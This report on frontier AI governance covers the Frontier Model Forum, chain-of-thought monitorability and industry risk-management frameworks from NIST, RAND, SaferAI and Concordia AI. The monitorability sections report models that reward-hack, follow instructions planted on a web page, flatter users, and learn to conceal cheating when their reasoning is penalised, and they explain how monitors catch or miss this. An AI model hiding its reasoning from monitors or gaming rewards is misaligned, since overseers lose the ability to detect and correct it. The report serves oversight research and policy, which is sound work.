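The case for the Forum is that its members know things outsiders don't. They have the models before release, the versions without refusals and the records of failed tests. An outside panel wouldn't easily discover that bottleneck tests near a threshold take up to a couple of weeks, or that testing an early snapshot of a model doesn't yet reliably predict how the finished model will behave. The Forum also publishes some awkward admissions, including that developers often don't properly check whether a benchmark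 measures what it should. Smaller developers and government testers can use this information without having to discover it themselves.

The main objection is that the Forum's members are helping to write the norms by which others will judge them. A regulator asking whether a company followed good industry practice would naturally consult a Forum report on the subject. Members have little reason to describe a practice as standard if they don't follow it, so the documents are likely to reflect roughly what all six can accept.

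Outside checks fit this pattern. The experts in the 2023 survey strongly favoured third-party audits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers how to run such checks "where appropriate". That condition could be reasonable, since some tests involve dangerous information and qualified assessors are scarce, but it also leaves the company to decide when a check is appropriate.

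This worry dates from the Forum's launch, when one commentator told Fortune (2023) that policymakers had to make sure industry input didn't lead to lax rules virtually co-written by the companies that stood to gain. That is fair, but policymakers can't judge how far to discount advice if they don't know who it comes from. The Forum could help by naming its authors and outside experts, publishing objections with the objectors' reasons, and setting up the Advisory Board that its founders planned. None of these steps would require a company to reveal dangerous details.

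Who the Forum answers to may soon matter more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that three of the Forum's founders were planning their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Unlike the Forum, which answers to its members, FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

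## From research paper to industry norm: keeping a model's written reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged developers to preserve readable *chains of thought*, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because this text helps people notice bad behaviour. Six months later, the Forum's brief turned much of their argument into recommended industry norms. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published enough about their own models to show where they follow the advice and where they don't.

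### Why people want to read it

A model fixing a bug might list possible causes, test one, notice a mistake and try another, all in ordinary English. Developers train models to reason this way because it improves their answers.

A model's written reasoning is useful for safety because a second AI system, called a *monitor*, can read it and flag suspicious passages. In 2025 OpenAI found that frontier reasoning models commonly stated their intentions outright. A model about to cheat on a task might write "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues describe a model that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Someone who saw only the payment would have found it harder to work out what went wrong.

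We can expect a model's written reasoning to be informative for two reasons. First, models sometimes need it. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, in which each new word passes through a fixed number of processing layers. When a calculation takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to store intermediate results in the text it writes, much as people do when they multiply long numbers on paper. Second, models often reason in text out of habit, even on easier tasks where they could skip it. Monitoring that depends on this habit is less reliable, because training can change it.

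The way developers train reasoning models also helps. They reward the model for a good final answer and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded. The reasoning has to lead to the right result but, unlike an ordinary chatbot reply, doesn't have to look helpful and harmless, so the model has little reason to clean it up.

Korbak and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, and that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety when the task is easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down.

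### How training could spoil it

Researchers measure *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it can see. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways developers might reduce it, often unintentionally.

The most direct threat to readable reasoning is grading the reasoning itself. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, contains offensive language or runs too long, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI found in 2025 that strong supervision of the reasoning could teach models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

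Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's written reasoning. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good may affect the reasoning too. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results but not for being easy to follow, so with enough of it the reasoning could also drift away from readable English.

Finally, a developer could choose an architecture that lets the model reason at length internally. Delaney, Guest and Araujo point out in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this might give comparable performance at lower cost. Companies would then face the same problem as with pausing, since each could fear that rivals will drop readable reasoning and pull ahead.

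### The 2025 position paper

The paper has 41 authors, and 25 of them worked at companies that train frontier models: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and Magic. Another six worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. The rest include Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Four well-known researchers who are not authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper.

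As with the Singapore Consensus, the authors wrote as individuals, so a signature from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't bind OpenAI. Even so, senior people at rival companies publicly agreed that a feature of their own products was worth protecting and easy to lose. The authors argue from existing experiments and from how Transformers work. They describe no systematic search for studies, no vote and no rating of the evidence, though position papers don't normally include these.

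Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to do three things:

- Build standard evaluations that show when a model's reasoning is monitorable enough.
- Run them periodically once credible ones exist, and publish the results, methods and limitations in *system cards*, the documents that companies release with new models.
- Weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

Under the last request, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. If it adopts an architecture without readable reasoning and deploys the model, it might record that decision in the system card.

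But Korbak and colleagues do not call for a ban on grading the reasoning. Training the reasoning steps directly, known as *process supervision*, could make models reason in safer ways, and the researchers think a developer might be justified in accepting a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. For the same reason, they warn against firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their present form.

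### The Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum's three-page *Issue Brief* (2026) on the subject, dated 27 January, cites five works, including the position paper. Every Forum member except Microsoft had at least one employee who co-wrote that paper, so the Forum was to some extent adopting its own members' advice.

The brief recommends that developers create and publish monitorability evaluations. "All else equal", they should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". They should also, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until other ways of looking inside a model give similar insight. Finally, they should treat monitorability as a key safety feature and use the evaluation scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

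| Matter | Position paper, July 2025 | Forum, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Results, methods and limitations in system cards | Results in model cards "as appropriate" |
| Grading the reasoning | A known danger, sometimes worth accepting | Prefer not to, all else equal |
| New architectures | Consider whether to proceed, and record the decision | Prefer ones that need written reasoning, all else equal |
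| Showing the reasoning to the public | No recommendation either way | "We refrain from recommending" it |

The Forum is more direct than the position paper on training and architecture, since it tells developers which choices to favor. But it asks for less openness, dropping the paper's request to publish methods and limitations and its suggestion that a company record why it chose an architecture without monitorable reasoning.

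The Forum qualifies several of its recommendations with "all else equal", explaining that other considerations may override them. Its example is process supervision, which future research might favour even at some cost to monitorability. The hedge is reasonable up to a point, since a flat rule would have been hard to defend when so little was known about that trade-off.

When a company chooses between two designs, all else is almost never equal, because one will be faster, cheaper or more capable. The Forum illustrates its advice with an easy case, a change that would slightly raise capability while making the reasoning much harder to read. The example does not help a developer weigh a large gain in capability against a moderate loss of readability. Under the brief, a company that overrides a recommendation also does not have to tell anyone or give its reasons.

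#### Why the Forum doesn't recommend publication

The Forum declines to recommend making chains of thought public, but it does not advise against it. Publication would let more people check the reasoning, but companies would be under pressure to tidy it up if customers and journalists could read every line. As in the warning about training text to look nice, the tidying could make the reasoning useless to a monitor. Korbak and colleagues raised the same worry but took no position on publication.

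This argument is sound but incomplete. The brief doesn't mention that the argument also suits the members commercially, because competitors can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI had already started on the first recommendation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) came out on 18 December, almost six weeks before the Forum's brief, and introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

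- **Intervention.** Testers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- **Process.** Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** Testers can measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

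In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. However, OpenAI found very low monitorability on one test of whether models bend their answers to please the user.

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at matched levels of ability. It found that a company could often replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, and get similar ability with better monitorability. The *monitorability tax* is the extra computation this takes, or the small loss of ability if the company uses the same amount of computation. A developer would need to know the size of this tax to apply "all else equal" seriously, but OpenAI's estimate comes from models that were each trained only once and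 tested mainly on mathematics, science and coding.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the technical account. In April 2026 the same team released code for computing the scores and most of the datasets, as described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Other developers can therefore run much the same tests, a hope expressed in the position paper.

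Hidden reasoning limits which models researchers can compare. OpenAI's comparison included only three models from other companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small version of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because the full text of their reasoning was available.

### What the disclosure audit found missing

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a workshop paper by Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, examined how far the reporting had spread. It proposed that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all four.

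Davies published an update in November with Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count access as a fifth indicator and add details of the model's architecture to it. Their audit runs to mid-October:

| Indicator | What it measures | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text | A shared scale; Google's measure matches the proposed one, and the others use their own |
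| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer | A full set of tests at any company; Google doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system | Common test scenarios, so scores aren't comparable |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Comparable tasks and metrics |

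Uplift is the best-covered indicator. OpenAI first reported it in a standard release in March 2026, and all three companies now earn full marks for it. Every company in the audit gets a "partial" on every other indicator, including naturalness, faithfulness, detection and access. Davies and Bearman infer that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item, but for indicators other than uplift, this is true only if partial reports count.

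The choice of indicators also involved a good deal of personal judgement. One researcher scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how informative each was and how easily outsiders could verify it, and a co-author reviewed the scores. They then asked about ten other researchers whether the top scores seemed reasonable. Only scores of 1 and 5 had definitions, and Davies and Bearman call the precise rankings only indicative.

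One rejected candidate, *optimization pressure*, matters a lot for the Forum's advice. It covers whether and how much training rewards or penalises the reasoning text, and it got the top score for informativeness and the bottom score for external verifiability. Leaving it out is defensible, since a disclosure nobody can check isn't worth much, but it means the audit doesn't measure whether companies follow the recommendation against training chains of thought to look nice. Davies and Bearman do ask for faithfulness scores from before and after training, which would reveal some of the damage, but outsiders depend on companies to disclose the cause.

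### Access for some, publication for none

The audit's call for third-party access is compatible with the Forum's refusal to recommend disclosure because they concern different readers. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside companies, under agreed terms. A METR evaluator who reads raw reasoning doesn't cause the public embarrassment that would tempt a company to clean it up. Restricting access also answers two other objections to disclosure, that competitors could train on the text and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer.

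The Forum's biosafety guidance from the previous March had a middle tier for trusted networks, between the public and the company. The Forum could easily have included one in its chain-of-thought brief, but didn't. The brief recommends that developers report their own scores, without suggesting that anyone check them. Naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift are all measured on the reasoning, so an outsider can't reproduce any of these measurements without the text.

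Some companies have given or offered limited access. Companies shared raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google says it may grant access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share information about architectures when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but considers the danger of leaks high. Each company decides case by case whether to grant access.

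### A model that reasons less in text

The advice faced its hardest test so far in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could complete far more tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could. Press reports attributed this to a "looped" design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed these reports.

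In January the Forum had expected that models' dependence on written reasoning would "likely continue to hold in the near future". About seven months later, that looked doubtful. In October, Google also described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Pachocki, who had both co-written the 2025 position paper, disagreed over Astra. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. Pachocki replied that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

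OpenAI followed part of that paper's advice by measuring monitorability and publishing a bad result, which brought it considerable criticism. Outsiders can't tell whether it followed the Forum's advice. If Astra uses a looped design, OpenAI went against the stated preference on architecture, but that preference holds only when all else is equal, and OpenAI could argue that the gain in ability was worth it. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Astra's release supports their conclusion, since the disclosure worked as intended and OpenAI released the model anyway.

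### Google's accidental experiment

Better evidence on grading a model's written reasoning appeared in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Anca Dragan also co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

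Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that searched only for words related to hacking would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

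Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the total grew in line with the 26% figure. By a rough calculation, it would have begun with about 89 admitted shortcuts and 11 silent ones, and ended with about 80 admitted and 46 silent. Someone counting only the shortcuts admitted in the text would see a fall of about a tenth, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the grader the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the change.

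In OpenAI's earlier finding, researchers applied the pressure on purpose. Google's result comes from another company and from the kind of mistake busy engineers make, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's set-up. It also weakens the case for making an exception, since the shortcuts increased despite the penalty. Knowing how the shortcuts changed in the comparison run would help show whether the penalty limited them at all.

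It is still one small run, which Google analysed afterwards and reported itself. It can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model, or how low exposure must be to be harmless. It also has no bearing on the architecture recommendation, which rests mainly on theory about Transformers and on what happens to monitorability in models such as Astra.

Other research suggests that this advice offers only partial protection, even when a company follows it strictly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that grading only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers reinforces it. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem.

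### Following the advice by accident and by design

Anthropic has made similar mistakes to Google's, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects its disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

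Redwood credits Anthropic with reporting the incidents, and notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on chains of thought for its safety claims at the time. It doesn't think the accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Its complaint is about process, because a company can sincerely hold the Forum's preference and still violate it for months. Many teams build training tasks, and any one of them can set up the grader incorrectly.

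The Forum's brief doesn't cover how to keep graders from seeing the reasoning by mistake, though the checks seem easy to do. Redwood suggests having someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the grader sees. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance of missing the problem is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly miss an error that affects fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, as Anthropic's earlier one did. For such rare errors, Redwood proposes an automated test in which engineers change the reasoning, keep the rest of the episode the same, and see whether the score changes.

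## Risk-management playbooks from NIST, RAND, SaferAI and Concordia AI

Mistakes such as Anthropic's accidental training on its models' reasoning can go unnoticed if a company has no routine for catching them. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had such routines, and four groups have tried to give AI developers something similar: NIST, the US standards agency; RAND, a US research organisation; SaferAI, a French non-profit; and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

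### The risk-management cycle

Most risk-management standards share five stages, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A hospital that wants software to flag possible tumours on chest scans might go through them like this:

1. Planning: it settles what the software is for, who will use it, whom a mistake would hurt, and how many missed tumours it can tolerate.
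2. Identification: it lists what could go wrong, such as scans from an unfamiliar machine, or radiologists who stop looking closely because the software found nothing.
3. Analysis: it estimates how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do.
4. Evaluation: it compares those estimates with the limit from the planning stage.
5. Mitigation: if the risk is over the limit, it adds a protection, such as a second reader for every scan, and then checks whether the risk is low enough.

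Throughout, the hospital keeps records, watches the results and consults the people affected.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Under US aviation rules, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets these limits, and outsiders can check the calculation.

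### Why older standards fit general-purpose models badly

The main international standards on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, were largely written for narrow systems like the hospital's. At the planning stage, a developer has to state the system's intended use, which the hospital can do in a sentence. This is difficult for a frontier developer because its model has thousands of uses, including many it won't have thought of, and criminals will look for more. *Open Problems* finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

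Planning also requires a list of everyone the system affects. One standard's list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers. For a general-purpose model, the list would include almost everyone. The standards also ask each organisation to identify its role, such as producer or customer. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result is both, and there is no standard way to record which company is responsible for which part.

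The limit on risk causes the most trouble. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and leave out how likely anyone is to be harmed. Two models with the same test score could carry very different risks if one has a million anonymous users and the other has fifty vetted ones.

Many developers also judge *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and that baseline can shift, as it can with the Forum's biosafety thresholds. For example, if each of five releases were 10% riskier than the one before, the last would be about 60% riskier than the starting point. *Open Problems* compares this gradual increase to boiling a frog.

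The older standards still have some value for developers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, SaferAI and other groups, compared company policies with international standards and identified points where the two agree and could reinforce each other.

### NIST's general framework and its Playbook

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions, which roughly cover the cycle:

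| Function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decides who is responsible and what rules apply |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect |
| Measure | Analyses the risks it has found |
| Manage | Acts on them |

The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions and documents for each function. Under Map, for example, an organisation writes down why it is developing the system, what requirements the system must meet, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. The organisation also considers effects on individuals, communities and society. The Playbook is voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

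This works well for a bank that is buying a credit-scoring tool. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the framework emphasises defining risks in specific contexts of use, but a frontier developer often doesn't know how its model will be used. NIST has responded by writing supplements, including a 2024 profile for generative AI. Its most detailed advice for frontier developers is in a separate document.

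### Managing deliberate misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers deliberate use of a model to do harm, not accidents. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop a model.

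The document has seven objectives and twenty practices that could help a developer meet them. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that would show the developer had followed it.

| Objective | What the developer does | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Identify misuse risk | Forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, and works out who might misuse them | A list of threats, with a risk assessment for each |
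| Plan | Matches expected abilities to safeguards and sets aside time and staff | Planned safeguards, and steps to take if they prove inadequate |
| Protect the model | Assesses who might steal it and secures it against them | Results of mock break-ins |
| Measure risk | Tests the model, and has *red teams* attack its safeguards as a criminal would | Test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them |
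| Mitigate before release | Adds safeguards, reassesses, and limits or delays the release if necessary | The grounds for deciding that the risk was under control |
| Monitor and respond | Watches for misuse, rewards people who report flaws | A promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith |
| Disclose | Publishes regular reports and shares information about misuse | A public transparency report |

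NIST recommends that a red team know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the developer should consider making its task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model. NIST also advises companies not to develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises later.

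A developer can replace any of the practices, but NIST suggests that it keep similar records and explain why its alternative works at least as well. This suits a field where methods change every few months, because developers can adopt better methods but should still explain why they dropped a practice.

The document is weaker on the final decision, because the developer judges whether the remaining risk is within "the organization's risk tolerances" and also sets those tolerances. A company with a high tolerance could follow all twenty practices, keep perfect records and still release a dangerous model.

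#### What the public comments changed

The first draft of NIST's guide to managing misuse risk came out in July 2024. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, reports that the second draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to include incident reporting and to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft has a practice on reporting misuse incidents, but none of its twenty practices covers networks of agents.

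SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever NIST had no technical guidance for it. The second draft instead says in a footnote that some objectives may be out of reach with current science, and that in those cases the practices help a developer move towards them. Labels on individual practices would have been more useful, because developers could have seen which of the twenty rest on proven methods. Industry did get some of what it wanted. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

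The second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and sites that host models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) and the civil-liberties group CDT (2025) also commented.

#### An unfinished document

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, basing it partly on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order five days later, and in June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an update added in March 2026, Werner still calls the document a draft and describes the project as active as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it.

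A draft can still guide a safety team, but it is a poor standard for a court or a customer to apply, because the agency hasn't approved a final version. The text also predates the rapid spread of AI agents in 2025.

### RAND's security levels

NIST advises developers to protect a model in proportion to its risk but leaves open how much protection a given model needs. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gives developers a scale for deciding. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. It then sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand, and recommends preliminary measures for reaching them.

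| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

The scale is useful because it describes the kind of attacker a company expects to stop. A company at level 3 expects to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a general claim of "strong security." An auditor can test a level 3 claim by hiring people with roughly a gang's skills to try to break in.

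Other documents now use RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety policy uses them to set out how well the company should protect models that reach its critical capability levels. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that can stop state-backed thieves, which would fall at level 4 or above. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker assumed that most of the audience had already read the RAND report. Personal connections probably helped the levels spread, since Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the first company safety policies, is among those Nevo and colleagues thank for editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

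Level 5, the top of the scale, is hard to reach and hard to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to write its requirements, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Nobody outside state agencies can imitate such attackers convincingly, so a claim to have reached level 5 would rest more on expert argument than on tests.

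Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas behind it. RAND later extended the framework to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The report draws on expert discussions and a targeted literature review. RAND describes it as a way to work out what protection an insight would need, but developers still have to decide which insights are worth protecting.

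### SaferAI's framework

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer first set a *risk tolerance*, a step that company policies usually skip. The tolerance is a level of risk the developer commits not to exceed, stated as a probability of a certain amount of harm per year. Campos and colleagues argue that without one, risk can keep rising with capability while safeguards fall further behind.

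The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements:

- A *key risk indicator* signals how dangerous the model has become, such as its score on a test of hacking skill.
- A *key control indicator* shows how well the protections work, such as the share of harmful requests that get past them.

When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator has to reach a matching one, or development stops until it does. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the strength of the control determines the third.

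#### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the risk calculation is much simpler than a real one would be. Suppose a developer decides that its new AI model may add at most a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that costs over $500 million. Its experts think about 20 criminal groups would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help each year. For each score the model might get on a hacking test, they also estimate how often an attempt would succeed if nothing stopped the model from helping.

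| Score on the hacking test | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Yearly risk with no safeguards | Attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 0.04% | 0.8% | None |
| 60% to 75% | 0.5% | About 10% | 90% |
| Above 75% | 2% | About 33% | 97.5% |

A model that scores 50% is within the tolerance even if its safeguards do nothing. If a later version scores 65%, the yearly risk without safeguards rises to about 10%, and the developer has to show that its filters and account checks stop at least nine in ten attempts. If its red team succeeds in one in five attempts, the risk is about 2%, twice the tolerance, and the developer has to pause and improve the safeguards.

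A gang that steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so the developer also needs a control against theft. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain RAND's security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

The second column is the weakest part of the calculation because it contains only expert guesses. If the experts put the success rate at 0.5% and it is really 1.5%, the developer will meet every threshold while running three times the risk it promised. Campos and colleagues suggest a *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. They acknowledge that linking test scores to real-world risk in this way is still difficult.

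The exercise is still worth doing because an outsider can dispute an explicit guess of 0.5%, whereas a policy that promises to keep risk "acceptable" is too vague to dispute.

#### Who sets the tolerance and who checks

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, developers should set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the standards of other industries. One of the paper's illustrative tolerances, up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, is far looser than anything a nuclear regulator would accept. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in seven years is about 52%.

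The framework also separates the people who take risks from the people who question them. A senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer, who owns no risks, advises and challenges that manager. A board committee oversees both, and internal auditors report to the board.

A developer records all of this in a *risk register*, which lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and their paired thresholds, and a plan of action. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of the work before the final training run, when there is no release date to meet. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from the computing power they plan to use, and can start early on strong security, which takes a long time to build.

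*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company policies by criteria drawn from this framework. SaferAI contributed to one of those policies, G42's, according to the paper's footnotes.

### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that also trains its own models, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework as an exemplar for developers to adopt. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026.

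The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a *yellow line* is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed the yellow line as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. The lines sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Usual response | Response if the developer plans to publish the weights |
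|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard protections | Publish, if the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips out the safeguards |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, or only to vetted users, or through the developer's own servers |
| Red | Restrict development and release | Suspend the release |

The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In the 2025 version, one biological red line was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework paired it with tests of biological knowledge and research skills such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Such tests work reasonably well as a yellow line, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model has crossed a red line, as Anthropic found with its own quick tests of biological knowledge.

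#### Models that anyone can download

The framework's treatment of open-weight models matters because many of the best ones come from China. Its usual tools for the yellow zone are user identity checks, input and output filters, and monitoring of how customers use the model, but these work only when the developer runs the model itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), a companion written by staff of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is meant to fill this gap.

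The playbooks recommend testing what a well-resourced attacker could get an open model to do after further training, and treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. A professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result for anyone to use, without special skill. Where possible, developers should act before the weights exist, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

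Tse and colleagues set the threshold by weighing four things together, rather than by a calculation like SaferAI's: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. That is realistic, but once a model's weights are published, people in every country can get them, so the developer would presumably have to plan for the least prepared country. An overall judgement is also harder for outsiders to check than a number.

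They leave out loss-of-control risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than in closed models. That seems too quick, because a developer can shut down a closed model that starts to misbehave but can't recall copies of an open one.

#### Have Chinese developers used it?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the framework to other companies' models as well as its own. Its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven risk areas and placed every model in the green or yellow zone. None crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report to version 1.5 in February. The reports show that the framework is usable, but they are weaker evidence that others accept it, because the laboratory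 helped write the thresholds.

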